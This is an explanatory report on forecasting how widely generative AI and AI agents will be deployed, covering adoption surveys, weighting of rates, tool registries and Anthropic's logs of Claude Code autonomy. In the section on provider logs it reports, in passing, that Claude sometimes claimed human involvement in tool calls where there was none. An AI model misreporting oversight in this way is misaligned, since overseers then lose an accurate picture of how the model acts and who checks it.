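# Forecasting the Near-Term Deployment of Generative and Agentic AI, and Planning Governance Around It

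## What is being forecast, and why planners need it

Near-term deployment forecasting estimates how widely people and organisations will use AI systems over the next few years, for which tasks, and how much freedom those systems will have to act on their own. The near term here runs to about the end of 2030. Legislators, regulators and AI companies use these estimates to plan, because a law or technical standard can take as long to prepare as a new product takes to spread.

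### Generative AI and AI agents

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, code or other content on request. An AI agent combines a generative model with tools and carries out a task in several steps, with limited human direction. For example, if a customer wants a refund for a broken kettle, a shop worker can ask a chatbot to draft the reply, then check it, send it and make the payment by hand. An agent looks up the order, checks it against the refund policy, issues the refund and emails the customer. The worker can quickly fix a mistake in the draft before sending it, but if the agent approves a refund by mistake, it has already paid out the shop's money.

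A tool is a function that a model can call to read or change something outside itself. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorts tools into those for perception (reading data), reasoning (analysing it) and action (editing a file, sending an email, making a payment). An agent's tools limit what it can do, while its autonomy depends on how someone has configured it. For example, with the same model and tools, a refund agent can wait for a person to approve each payment or work through a day's queue unattended. A count of agents is therefore of little use to a planner without some idea of what the agents can read or change and who approves their actions.

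The term "agentic AI" has no settled definition. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a summary of work by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, reserves it for systems of several co-ordinated agents that pursue complex goals over long periods. Many people use "agentic AI" and "AI agent" interchangeably, and one broad definition is enough for most planning, but the ambiguity still causes problems. Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, interviewed 20 people who build, install or use AI in American health care and found no shared idea of what "agentic" means, which lets developers, hospitals and regulators each place responsibility for a failure with someone else. Forecasts are also hard to compare, because two predictions about "agents in hospitals" may count different things.

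### Five dates for one hospital tool

Capability, release, deployment, adoption and intensity of use each have their own date, and these dates can be far apart. The following example, with invented dates and numbers, is a tool that reads family doctors' hospital referral letters, sorts them by urgency and books the appointments.

Capability is what a model can do in tests. In March 2026 a model sorts 2,000 old referral letters as accurately as experienced nurses do. This result is weaker than it looks, because such tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped prepare for governments, calls this problem the "evaluation gap".

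Release is the moment when a developer offers the system to users. A company puts the referral tool on sale in October 2026.

Deployment starts when someone puts the system to work on real tasks. The first hospital starts using the tool on live letters in February 2028, after connecting it to its patient records, training its staff and obtaining the regulator's approval. Bengio and colleagues use "deployment" both for making a system available and for putting it into operation. The two are worth separating because the first live letter comes sixteen months after the sale.

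Adoption is the use of AI across a population, and an adoption rate is the share of a stated population that uses AI, under a stated definition of use. If 100 of a country's 200 hospitals use an AI tool at the end of 2030, the adoption rate is 50%. Diffusion is the process by which use spreads, in this case from one hospital to 100.

Intensity of use covers how often adopters use a system, how much of their work they use it for, and how much autonomy they give it. Suppose the tool handles one letter in ten at each of the 100 hospitals, and a nurse confirms every booking. If all hospitals are the same size, the tool handles 5% of the country's referrals. It might start booking without a nurse's confirmation in 2033, or it might never do so.

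The invented timetable is close to the real record. Medical AI that matches human diagnostic accuracy in research often needs another three to five years for approval, integration and training before wide deployment, according to Bengio and colleagues, whereas coding assistants spread widely among software developers within one to four years of release. The nurse's click is also realistic. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues report that health-care AI systems sold as autonomous agents work under near-total human oversight because of safety, regulation and liability.

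Even a single product's release can have several dates. OpenAI introduced its personal agents, called dots, in September 2026 for its Pro plan and some business plans. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that in December the company opened them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide and, for Pro and two business plans, to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. The payment service that dots can use remained open only to Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States. Dots are on by default in large-company workspaces, so a firm can have the agent before any employee has given it a task.

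Even when a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) are free to download, many organisations may lack the hardware to run it. The Chinese company Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026, offered it online immediately and published the weights eleven days later. Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialised AI chips, which few organisations have. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) therefore proposes that records of model releases list four dates: announcement, hosted access, downloadable weights, and actual deployment by each kind of user.

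The date that matters depends on the decision. In the hospital case, a ministry with a training budget needs the adoption curve, while a legislator who wants to settle liability for wrong bookings needs to know when bookings might no longer require a nurse's click.

### Forecasting use and forecasting human-level AI

The better-known AI forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Bengio and colleagues define as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. These forecasts estimate when such a system might exist, while deployment forecasts estimate how widely AI will be used in a given year, such as the share of hospitals that will use booking agents in 2029. Test scores and computing power help in forecasting AGI, but surveys, sales, approval times and budgets are more useful for forecasting deployment.

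Human-level AI could arrive before AI is widely used or after. Even if it existed in 2028, the referral tool would still need approval and a connection to the patient records. The models of 2026 could also spread through most of the world's offices without human-level AI existing before 2050. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, therefore treats the speed of spread as a separate dispute, the "diffusion crux".

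Those who expect rapid diffusion point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch, that competition between firms and between states drives adoption, and that partial automation of office work could speed up the next round of automation. Those who expect slow diffusion point to approvals, liability, the need to reorganise firms, and the machines and buildings that physical work requires. Those who expect rapid diffusion reply that electricity took decades to produce measurable productivity gains but still transformed the economy.

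The view that AI will spread slowly owes much to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides on their joint work, separates four stages: inventing a method, building products on it, early adoption, and later adaptation to the technology. A review on the legal-scholarship site Jotwell gives the example of a language model, then a legal research tool that runs on it, then law firms adopting the tool en masse, and reports the pair's view that diffusion is still a distant goal. That view now looks weak if diffusion is measured by the number of users. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* appeared in July 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT's launch. The view is more convincing if the measure is how much work has changed. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a November 2025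 survey in which 41% of American workers used generative AI at work but only 12% did so daily.

The two camps are largely describing different populations. Anyone can open a chatbot in a browser, but a hospital has to do integration work and paperwork before it can use an agent. A forecast that specifies its population and its measure of use avoids most of this disagreement. The date of human-level AI still matters in one respect, because systems that could do the integration work and paperwork themselves might shorten the delays on which the slow view rests. No one knows how much they would speed up a regulator's approval or a court's ruling on liability.

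### Who plans by these forecasts

For some dangers, such as help with building weapons, planners can sensibly start by regulating models according to what they can do in tests. Other dangers come from the number of systems in use and the ways they interact. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives two examples. In a monoculture, one or a few models become so common that a subtle flaw in them turns up everywhere. In a cascading failure, many agents in a connected system, such as a financial market, set off one another's errors. No test of a single model can reveal either danger, so planners have to forecast how many agents there will be, where they will be used, and what powers they will have.

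Legislators have to set a law's scope, definitions and starting date, usually years before it takes effect. If a definition depends on whether a system "acts autonomously", a setting that the hospital can change in an afternoon will determine whether the law covers the referral tool.

Regulators must decide early which experts to hire and what information to collect. They currently have little evidence to go on, because surveys often fail to distinguish agents from chatbots. Stein tried to address this gap in a study of 177,436 publicly available agent tools. In a trial with the UK's financial authorities, Stein tracked the tools that let agents make transactions. This tracking can alert regulators to such transactions before the banks' own reports do.

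Standards bodies choose what to test, what an agent should log and how it should identify itself to other software. They have the most influence before suppliers build their own incompatible versions. One example is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose AI risk framework many organisations follow voluntarily.

Ministries decide about money, training, electricity and public purchasing, so they are concerned with readiness, meaning the infrastructure, skills, institutions and rules that a country, sector or organisation needs to use AI and govern its use. Readiness can trail well behind use. Goron's *Ireland rises to third globally for AI adoption* reports a Microsoft survey in which 63% of workers in Ireland use AI tools at work, but only 40% say they have had enough training or guidance.

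Safety teams at AI companies have the shortest deadlines. Before a release, they must decide which actions an agent may take alone, what to monitor and whom to exclude at first. OpenAI, for instance, makes the user confirm every payment by a dot. If most users come to click "confirm" without looking, the safeguard will lose much of its value. A safety team that has forecast how people will use the product may be able to build a replacement in time.

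### Rules that come too late, and rules for uses that never come

One planning error is to issue a rule after practices are established. By then firms have bought the systems and signed the contracts, staff have dropped their old routines, and a change that would have been easy at the start is much harder. Some steps are irreversible. Bengio and colleagues note, for example, that nobody can recall an open model's weights after release. This error is easy to make with agents because their use changes quickly. Stein found that action tools rose from 27% of agent-tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, measured by downloads. A regulator who spent that period writing guidance for agents that mostly look things up would have published it when most agent use involved taking actions. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines frameworks on four continents, including the EU's AI Act and guidance from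 Singapore, New Zealand and the UK's data protection regulator, and describes the gap between agents and the rules as structural and recurrent.

The opposite error is to make a rule for a use that never comes. Such a rule burdens firms for no benefit, takes up legislators' time, and may be hard to remove, which is why Bengio and colleagues warn that early action can entrench ineffective measures. They call the choice between acting too soon and waiting too long for proof the "evidence dilemma".

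Lawmakers can make both errors in a single law. Suppose a parliament believes the companies selling medical agents and settles who is liable when an agent treats a patient alone. Interviews by Aránguiz Dias and colleagues suggest that hospitals do not allow this, so the law would go unused. In practice, a doctor reviews the system's suggestions, and the law would not provide the rule needed now for that arrangement. Under American malpractice law, the doctor can be held liable both for following a harmful suggestion and for ignoring a helpful one.

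Advocates of early action on robots run a similar risk. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) argues for preparing rules for robots that run on general AI models, but acknowledges that there is little direct evidence of their deployment so far. It proposes making deployment visible first and tying policy adjustments to thresholds that regulators can revise. That limits the harm from a wrong forecast, provided that someone collects the deployment data.

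Which error is more dangerous depends on the setting, because AI use in late 2026 is so uneven. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, Mediasat reports. The strongest agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the independent evaluator METR, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. Microsoft's figures for the second quarter of 2026, reported in Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026), put generative AI use at 73.3% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 16.2% across the global South. A rule for software agents drafted today may already be late, while hospitals and countries where few people have used a chatbot may still have time to prepare.

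## Measuring how widely generative AI is used now

A deployment forecast needs a measured rate of current adoption as its baseline. Careful surveys of the United States in late 2025 found that 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, and 78% of the workforce had employers that used AI. A forecaster who picks the wrong rate can start with a baseline that is off by a factor of four.

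Different measures of AI use can give very different results. Suppose a town has nine shops with ten staff each and one factory with 910 staff. Only the factory uses AI, and 200 of its staff work with it. Then 10% of the town's firms use AI, 20% of its workers use it, and 91% of its workers have an employer that uses it.

### Whom each survey counts

The 18% comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which the US Census Bureau runs every two weeks. According to the Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), it samples about 1.2 million businesses a year and splits them into six panels, so each business gets an invitation every twelve weeks. The survey excludes farms and public administration, so a ministry can't use it to measure AI use in its own offices. Answering is voluntary, and Allen counts about 20,000 responses per round at the end of 2025.

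Since November 2025 the Bureau has asked whether the business used AI "in any of its business functions" in the last two weeks. It corrects for missing answers by state, sector and three size classes, the largest of which starts at 20 employees. If firms that use AI are more willing to answer than otherwise similar firms, the correction will not account for the difference, which matters because few firms reply. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports a response rate of around 10%, or about 117,000 businesses, for a longer set of AI questions added between November 2025 and February 2026.

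The 41% comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of American adults aged 18 to 64 run by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. Its generative AI questions get 5,000 to 6,000 responses a quarter. The main question for workers, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", sets no time limit, so someone who tried a chatbot once last spring could say yes. Such people seem to inflate the figure only slightly, since Allen reports that 35% of workers had used generative AI for work in the previous week.

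The 78% comes from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs among senior executives. Its AI questions drew 1,032 responses in November 2025. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bank recruits executives by telephone and does not pay them, because paid online panels attract impostors. Executives tick whichever of seven technologies their firm uses: text generation with large language models, visual content creation, machine learning for data, image processing, robotics, autonomous vehicles, and "other". A firm that uses robots but no language models therefore counts as an AI user. The figure for text generation alone is 54%.

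The 78% is also easy to misquote. Yotzov and colleagues describe it as the share of American firms that use AI, but Allen identifies it as an employment-weighted rate. Counting every firm in the sample equally gives 69.4%.

### Firm-weighted and employment-weighted rates

A firm-weighted rate of AI use counts each firm once, while an employment-weighted rate weights each firm by its number of employees. In the United States, the employment-weighted rate is higher because almost all firms are small, but most people work for large firms, which use AI more.

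Allen's size classes are enough to calculate both. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts adoption in spring 2026 at 37% for firms with 250 or more employees and 32% for those with 100 to 249. The 25% and 17% rates for the smaller classes are assumptions.

| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | Adoption rate | Points added to firm-weighted rate | Points added to employment-weighted rate |
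|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 17% | 16.15 | 4.52 |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 25% | 0.65 | 1.90 |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 32% | 0.48 | 3.10 |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 37% | 0.33 | 20.79 |
| All firms | 100% | 100% | | 17.6 | 30.3 |

Each entry in the last two columns is a share of firms or employment multiplied by an adoption rate. For the largest firms, 0.9% × 37% adds a third of a percentage point to the firm-weighted rate, while 56.2% × 37% adds almost 21 points to the employment-weighted rate. The same survey answers therefore give an adoption rate of about 18% when weighted by firm and about 30% when weighted by employment. These results are close to the real figures, which Bonney and colleagues estimate at 18% and 32% for the months around the turn of the year.

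Adoption has risen since then, but the gap remains. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026), by the software developer Simon Willison, averages six rounds of the survey up to early October 2026. The average rates are 40.7% for the largest firms, 33.5% and 27.9% for the two middle size classes, and between 21% and 24% for the groups with fewer than 50 staff. The same calculation, using 23% for firms with fewer than 50 staff, gives an overall rate of about 23% of firms, or 34% when weighted by employment.

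### The rest of the distance to 78%

Weighting alone cannot explain the executives' figure. Even if every American firm with 250 or more employees used AI and smaller firms kept the rates in the table, the employment-weighted rate would be only about 66%. The executives in the Atlanta survey must therefore also be reporting more AI use at smaller firms than the Census Bureau finds, or counting different things as AI.

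Estimates of AI use from the same few months range from 18% to 78%. Weighting by employment raises the Census Bureau's rate from 18% to 32%. When the Bureau asks whether a firm's workers use AI in their tasks, the employment-weighted rate is 41%. Bonney and colleagues found that staff sometimes use AI for their work in firms that have not formally adopted it. In the Atlanta survey of executives, the rate is 54% for text generation with language models and 78% for all seven technologies together. The surveys have different samples, so the gaps between these figures are only a rough guide. Still, the largest gap, from 54% to 78%, comes mostly from technologies that are not generative AI, so 54% is the better figure for planning around generative AI.

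The 41% in that sequence is easy to confuse with the 41% of workers in the population survey, but the two figures measure different things. If ten people in a company of 1,000 draft emails with a chatbot, all 1,000 employees count towards the employment-weighted rate, but only the ten count as users in a survey of workers.

Estimates also depend on who answers the survey. The polling company Gallup asks employees whether their organisation has adopted AI to improve how it works. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) reports that 41% said yes in February 2026, up three points from the previous quarter. The late-2025 figure was therefore about 38%, much closer to the Census Bureau's 32% than to the 78% estimate, although all three estimate the share of workers whose employer uses AI.

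Yotzov and colleagues argue that executives know their firms best, and an employee may not know that the finance department uses machine learning. Executives may, however, feel pressure to report AI use as proof of efficiency, a bias that Allen considers possible but unmeasured. Lack of knowledge among the Census Bureau's respondents could explain only a little of the gap. About 10% to 11% of them answered "do not know" at the end of 2025, so even if all those firms used AI, the firm-weighted rate would stay below 30%. Allen treats the executives' figure as an upper bound on access to AI at work, which seems right.

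### How a new question raised the American figure

Until October 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in "producing goods or services", so an accountancy firm that wrote its advertisements with a chatbot could honestly answer no. On 17 November the Bureau changed the wording to "any of its business functions", and the measured share of firms using AI rose from about 10% to 17%.

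A federal government shutdown stopped the survey between 6 October and 16 November, so the Bureau never asked firms the two questions in the same weeks, and no one can say exactly how much of the jump is due to the change in wording. The wording almost certainly explains most of it, because the rate rose by seven points in about six weeks, after rising by 3.9 points in a whole year under the old question.

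Allen finds that the new question raised the reported rate by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing, so multiplying all the old figures by 1.7 does not make them comparable with the new ones. Each industry would need its own conversion. Willison's chart leaves a gap between the two series, which is safer.

The old question covered only firms' use of AI in production, and a survey of firms cannot give the share of people who use AI. Forecasters who missed this took the wrong baseline from it. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* weighted the last figures under the old wording by employment and concluded that the share of Americans using AI at work had slipped to 11%. The population survey put the share of people who use AI at 37% in the third quarter of 2025 and 41% in the fourth. The firm data did show a slowdown, and Allen also sees growth easing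 from the second quarter of 2025.

The old wording also made American firms appear to use AI less than European ones, even though surveys of workers find more AI use in the United States. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) explains that the main European survey covers 32 countries and excludes firms with fewer than ten employees. The survey asks firms whether they use any of eight listed technologies, such as speech recognition and image recognition, for any purpose. Among firms in the European Union that use AI, only 21% use it in production, while 35% use it in marketing and sales.

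The economists then tested how much the difference in purpose could explain. In European countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average about five times the share using it in production. In early 2025 about 7% of American firms used AI in production, so the European ratio implied that about 34% used it for some purpose. When the Census Bureau broadened its question, it found 17%, half the prediction. The method would have predicted 45% from the October 2025 figure of 10%.

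Leaving out the smallest firms, as the Europeans do, changes the American rate very little. The economists think the list of named technologies explains much of the remaining gap, presumably because it reminds people of tools they would not otherwise think of as AI. They note that the Census Bureau found higher rates both times it added more detailed questions. The explanation is plausible, but no one has yet tested it by putting the European list to American firms in the regular survey. American firms might also use AI in fewer departments than European ones, in which case the five-to-one ratio would not apply to them. Until someone settles this, a planner should not read a difference between the Census Bureau's rate and a European one as a lead or a lag.

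The Bureau changed its question again in October 2026. An executive order had told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", so since 19 October the Bureau has asked firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that in the next round the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, while "no" fell from 65.8% to 61.9% and "yes" from 24.6% to 24.2%. No one has established that the new name caused the rise in "do not know" answers.

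The small drop in "yes" answers is weak evidence that use is falling, because the share saying yes among firms that gave a definite answer rose slightly, from 27% to 28%. It would be sensible for planners to track this share alongside the published rate until the "do not know" answers stabilize, and to mark October 2026 on charts as a possible break in the data.

### The figures for late 2026

Goldman Sachs's tracker of 1 December, which draws on the Census Bureau's survey, put the share of American firms using AI at 25%, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). Among workers, the population survey's rate of generative AI use reached 45.2% in the second quarter, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026).

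Gallup has the most recent figures for employees. It asks about AI in general and counts anyone who uses it at work at least a few times a year, so its overall rate is slightly higher than the population survey's. Gallup (2026) found in August that 53% of employees used AI at work and 16% used it daily. The earlier rows below come from Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* (2025), Kemp (2026), Fortune (2026) and Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026).

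| Gallup survey | Use AI at work at least a few times a year | At least a few times a week | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter 2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% |
| August 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 46% | about 25% | 12% |
| February 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| Second quarter 2026 | 52% | 30% | 15% |
| August 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% |

Gallup's daily-use figure is somewhat credible because the population survey, which asked different people a different question, also found 12% for late 2025. The two surveys' results differ more for occasional use, where answers depend on what people remember and what they count as AI.

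In the year to August 2026, the share of employees who use AI at all grew by about a sixth, while the share who use it daily grew by more than half. Taken alone, growth in overall use suggests a market nearing saturation, but the growth in daily use shows that habits are still forming quickly. Which measure to project depends on the decision the forecast is meant to inform, so it helps to choose the measure before drawing any curve.

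Even daily use can be light. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, senior executives used AI for an average of about 1.5 hours a week, and American employees reported about 1.8 hours, less than a twentieth of a 40-hour week. Firms also tend to use AI narrowly. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of firms using AI do so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Both findings date from around the start of 2026, and use has probably deepened since. The population survey also includes estimates of the share of working hours in which people use generative AI and the time it saves them, and the FRED Blog charts a steady rise in both.

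Goldschlag points out in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* that workers may not know they are using AI when a supplier has built it into ordinary software. All these figures therefore probably undercount AI use, and the undercount will grow as more accounting and scheduling programs include a model.

### Choosing the measure for the decision

The right baseline counts whatever the rule or budget will apply to. If a law puts a duty on each business, the planner needs a count of businesses, while a training budget depends on the number of people who use the tools.

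| Planning question | Measure to use | Latest US figure |
|---|---|---|
| How many businesses would a duty on AI users cover? | Firm-weighted rate (Census Bureau) | about 25%, late 2026 |
| How many workers need training or guidance? | Share of workers who use AI (population survey, Gallup) | 45% for generative AI, mid-2026; 53% for any AI, August 2026 |
| How many workers would notice if a tool failed or a rule withdrew it? | Daily use (Gallup) | 16%, August 2026 |
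| How many people work where the employer uses AI? | Employment-weighted rate | about 34% on the Census Bureau's rates, October 2026; at most 78% on the executives' answers, November 2025 |
| How many adults would a consumer rule protect? | Use outside work (population survey) | 55%, mid-2026 |

FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work* (2026) reports the rate for adults aged 18 to 64. It is higher than the rate for use at work, so a planner who relied on workplace surveys would underestimate how many people a chatbot rule affects.

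To measure growth, a planner needs a single series based on the same question throughout. The population survey has provided one since the third quarter of 2024, though its samples are small enough to produce some noise. In that series, use at work fell from 33% to 31% in the last quarter of 2024 and has risen every quarter since. The early dip probably reflects the sample more than workers giving up the tools. The Census Bureau's rate is usable only from November 2025, and October 2026 is in doubt. State governments also have less data to work with, since Goldschlag found that the Bureau withholds about 28% of its survey's state-level figures to protect confidential information.

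Planners sometimes need to count both firms and workers. Suppose a legislature requires firms that use AI to keep records of its use, but exempts those with fewer than 50 staff. At the adoption rates in the weighting example, the law would exempt about 92% of the firms that use AI but still cover about 85% of the people who work at such firms. A minister who saw only the share of firms might drop the exemption as a loophole, and one who saw only the share of workers might not notice how few firms the regulator would have to inspect.

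## Measuring how far AI agents are deployed

U.S. surveys of AI use don't measure how many firms use agents. The Census Bureau asks about AI in general and the population survey covers generative AI, so a shop worker who gets AI help with an email gives the same answer as one whose agent issues refunds all day.

Surveys that ask only whether a firm uses AI also fail to measure how much it uses. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 interactive agents at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. An adoption survey would count Anthropic the same as a firm where a single manager drafts letters with a chatbot. Anthropic is an extreme case, but the problem arises wherever one person can start several agents and leave them running.

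Planners can instead look at the tools developers publish for agents, the logs of companies that run agents, and business surveys with questions specifically about agents.

### Counting published tools

Agents act through tools, so the tools that developers publish are evidence of what agents can do. Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard released in November 2024. To let agents use a calendar, for example, a developer writes an MCP server, a small program that provides one or more tools, and posts it online.

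Stein found 73,338 candidates by searching the code-sharing site GitHub for projects that mention an MCP server and adding more from Smithery, a registry of such servers. After removing duplicates, projects with no stars from users, and entries that were not servers, Stein had 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. A language model then sorted the tools by whether they read, analyse or act, and by the kind of work they support. Fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools. They agreed with the model 81% of the time on whether a tool reads, analyses or acts, and 78% of the time on the kind of work, though they often disagreed with one another about the kind of work.

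Stein estimated use from monthly download counts in two software package registries. Only 3,854 servers had matching counts, so the findings about use are based on about a fifth of the servers.

Software development and other IT work account for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads. Business management, finance and customer service have 18% of the tools but only about 5% of the downloads. Total downloads grew from about 80,000 a month in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026.

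Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use, mainly because of tools that control a web browser or a whole computer. The rise was even steeper among servers published by registered companies, from 21% to 71%, so hobbyists do not explain it. Most action tools support medium-stakes work such as editing files, so the rise does not mean that most agents now make high-stakes decisions. The medical tools that Stein found, for example, can process images but not authorise prescriptions. Payments are the main exception, and the number of servers that can make them grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

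Public tools can also give early warning. A developer published an unofficial server for Google Calendar in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built a calendar tool into its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did.

The measure's weak point is that it counts downloads rather than uses. Suppose a software company's test system sets up a fresh machine fifty times a day and installs a browser tool each time, while an accountancy firm installs an invoicing tool once and its agent calls the tool 2,000 times a month. The software company adds about 1,500 downloads a month, and the accountancy firm adds one in total. Stein also assumes that each installation uses every tool on the server once, so a firm that installs a server only to read its data still adds to the count for action tools.

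Download counts also exclude tools that companies host remotely, build privately or offer as ready-made connections inside a chatbot. Stein compared the downloads with Smithery's own usage counts and concluded that the sample leans towards developers, because IT tools made up 90% of downloads but 80% of usage on Smithery. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) compared MCP servers with the software that the US Labor Department's occupational database lists for each job, and found that the servers covered at most 33% of that software. People in an occupation could therefore use agents heavily through software that has no public server.

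Tool monitoring will probably become less informative. A browser tool can book a flight or file a tax return, and its download count does not distinguish between these uses. Agents that write their own tools as needed will leave no public record. Tool monitoring is good for showing that developers have taken up a new kind of agent action, but it cannot measure the adoption rate.

### Reading a provider's logs

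A company that runs an agent can see what the agent does and when its user steps in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from the API that other companies use to build Claude into their products. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code but can study only individual tool calls made through the API.

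Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works on each turn before it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

The figure fell somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic attributes this to the number of users doubling by mid-February, which brought in many beginners, and to people returning from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. A planner who tracked only the longest turns might have wrongly concluded that users were losing trust in agents.

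At the time of Anthropic's study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they switched to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from checking each step in advance to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

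This is plausible for software, where people can test the result, but the data are not conclusive. Only about a third of interruptions supplied missing context or a correction. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks. Those who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, so some may have trusted it more from the start.

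Such a trend will be harder to see from now on. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that from 14 August 2026 new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode, in which a classifier screens commands. Users who had set their own default kept it. Anthropic says the classifier caught more dangerous commands in its tests than manual review did. Even if the change makes the product safer, approval rates from before and after it aren't directly comparable, much as with the Census Bureau's new wording, because the later rates also reflect Anthropic's choice of default.

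In a broader sample of 998,481 API tool calls, software engineering accounted for nearly half, and no other field had more than a few per cent. This probably overstates software's share of agent deployments, because a coding agent that edits files fifty times adds fifty calls to the sample, while an agent that sends one invoice reminder adds one.

Claude classified 80% of the calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, 73% as having some human involvement, and 0.8% as irreversible. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so 73% is best treated as a maximum. The irreversible calls number about 8,000 in the sample, although some may have been tests. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex.

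By spring 2026, people were using Claude Code for more than programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In that time the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on writing and data analysis doubled to about 20%. In a typical session, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average, about five for novices and twelve for experts. For planners, the split of decisions and the number of actions per prompt are better measures of autonomy than running time, which also depends on how fast the model works.

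The study excludes sessions in which Claude Code runs inside an automated pipeline with no one in the conversation. Anthropic says this non-interactive use makes up a substantial share of activity. It is presumably also the most autonomous, so the published figures leave out the use that would concern a regulator most.

A company's logs also cover only its own products, and outsiders cannot check them. Public code offers a partial alternative for measuring coding agents. Anthropic cites a study of 128,000 public GitHub projects that detected coding agents, from any company, in 16% to 23% of them at the end of October 2025. A follow-up found rates more than twice as high among projects created later. Both studies probably undercount, because they rely on agents leaving a label or a settings file behind.

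### The deployment overhang

Anthropic concluded from its February data that models can handle more autonomy than users give them, and called this gap the deployment overhang. If the gap is large, users or companies could make agents much more autonomous by changing their settings, without any new model. Planners who wait for the next model release would then miss the increase.

The longest turns lengthened smoothly, with no jump at each model release, which suggests growing trust, more ambitious tasks and a better product. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The staff data are weaker evidence of these causes, since better models could explain both changes.

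Anthropic also compares the longest agent turns in its data, about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete, half of the time, tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. As Anthropic acknowledges, the two figures are not comparable, because METR's is the time a person would need and Anthropic's is the time the agent runs. An agent could do a five-hour human job in 42 minutes, so the gap between the figures does not by itself show an overhang.

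Somerstep and colleagues tested the open model Kimi K2.5 on almost 5,000 simulated work tasks in nine occupations and found that it could complete more kinds of work than people asked of chatbots in public chat logs. However, the logs include conversations with models as old as GPT-3.5, so part of the gap comes from comparing a newer model with older ones. Kimi K2.5 also got only about 60% of the required tool calls right, which gives users good reason to limit its autonomy.

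The Decoder points out that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and OpenAI also argue that models can do more than people ask of them. All three companies profit when customers delegate more. This overhang probably exists, but no one has measured it, and it is likely to vary by field. In law or medicine, checking an agent's answer can take as much expertise as producing it.

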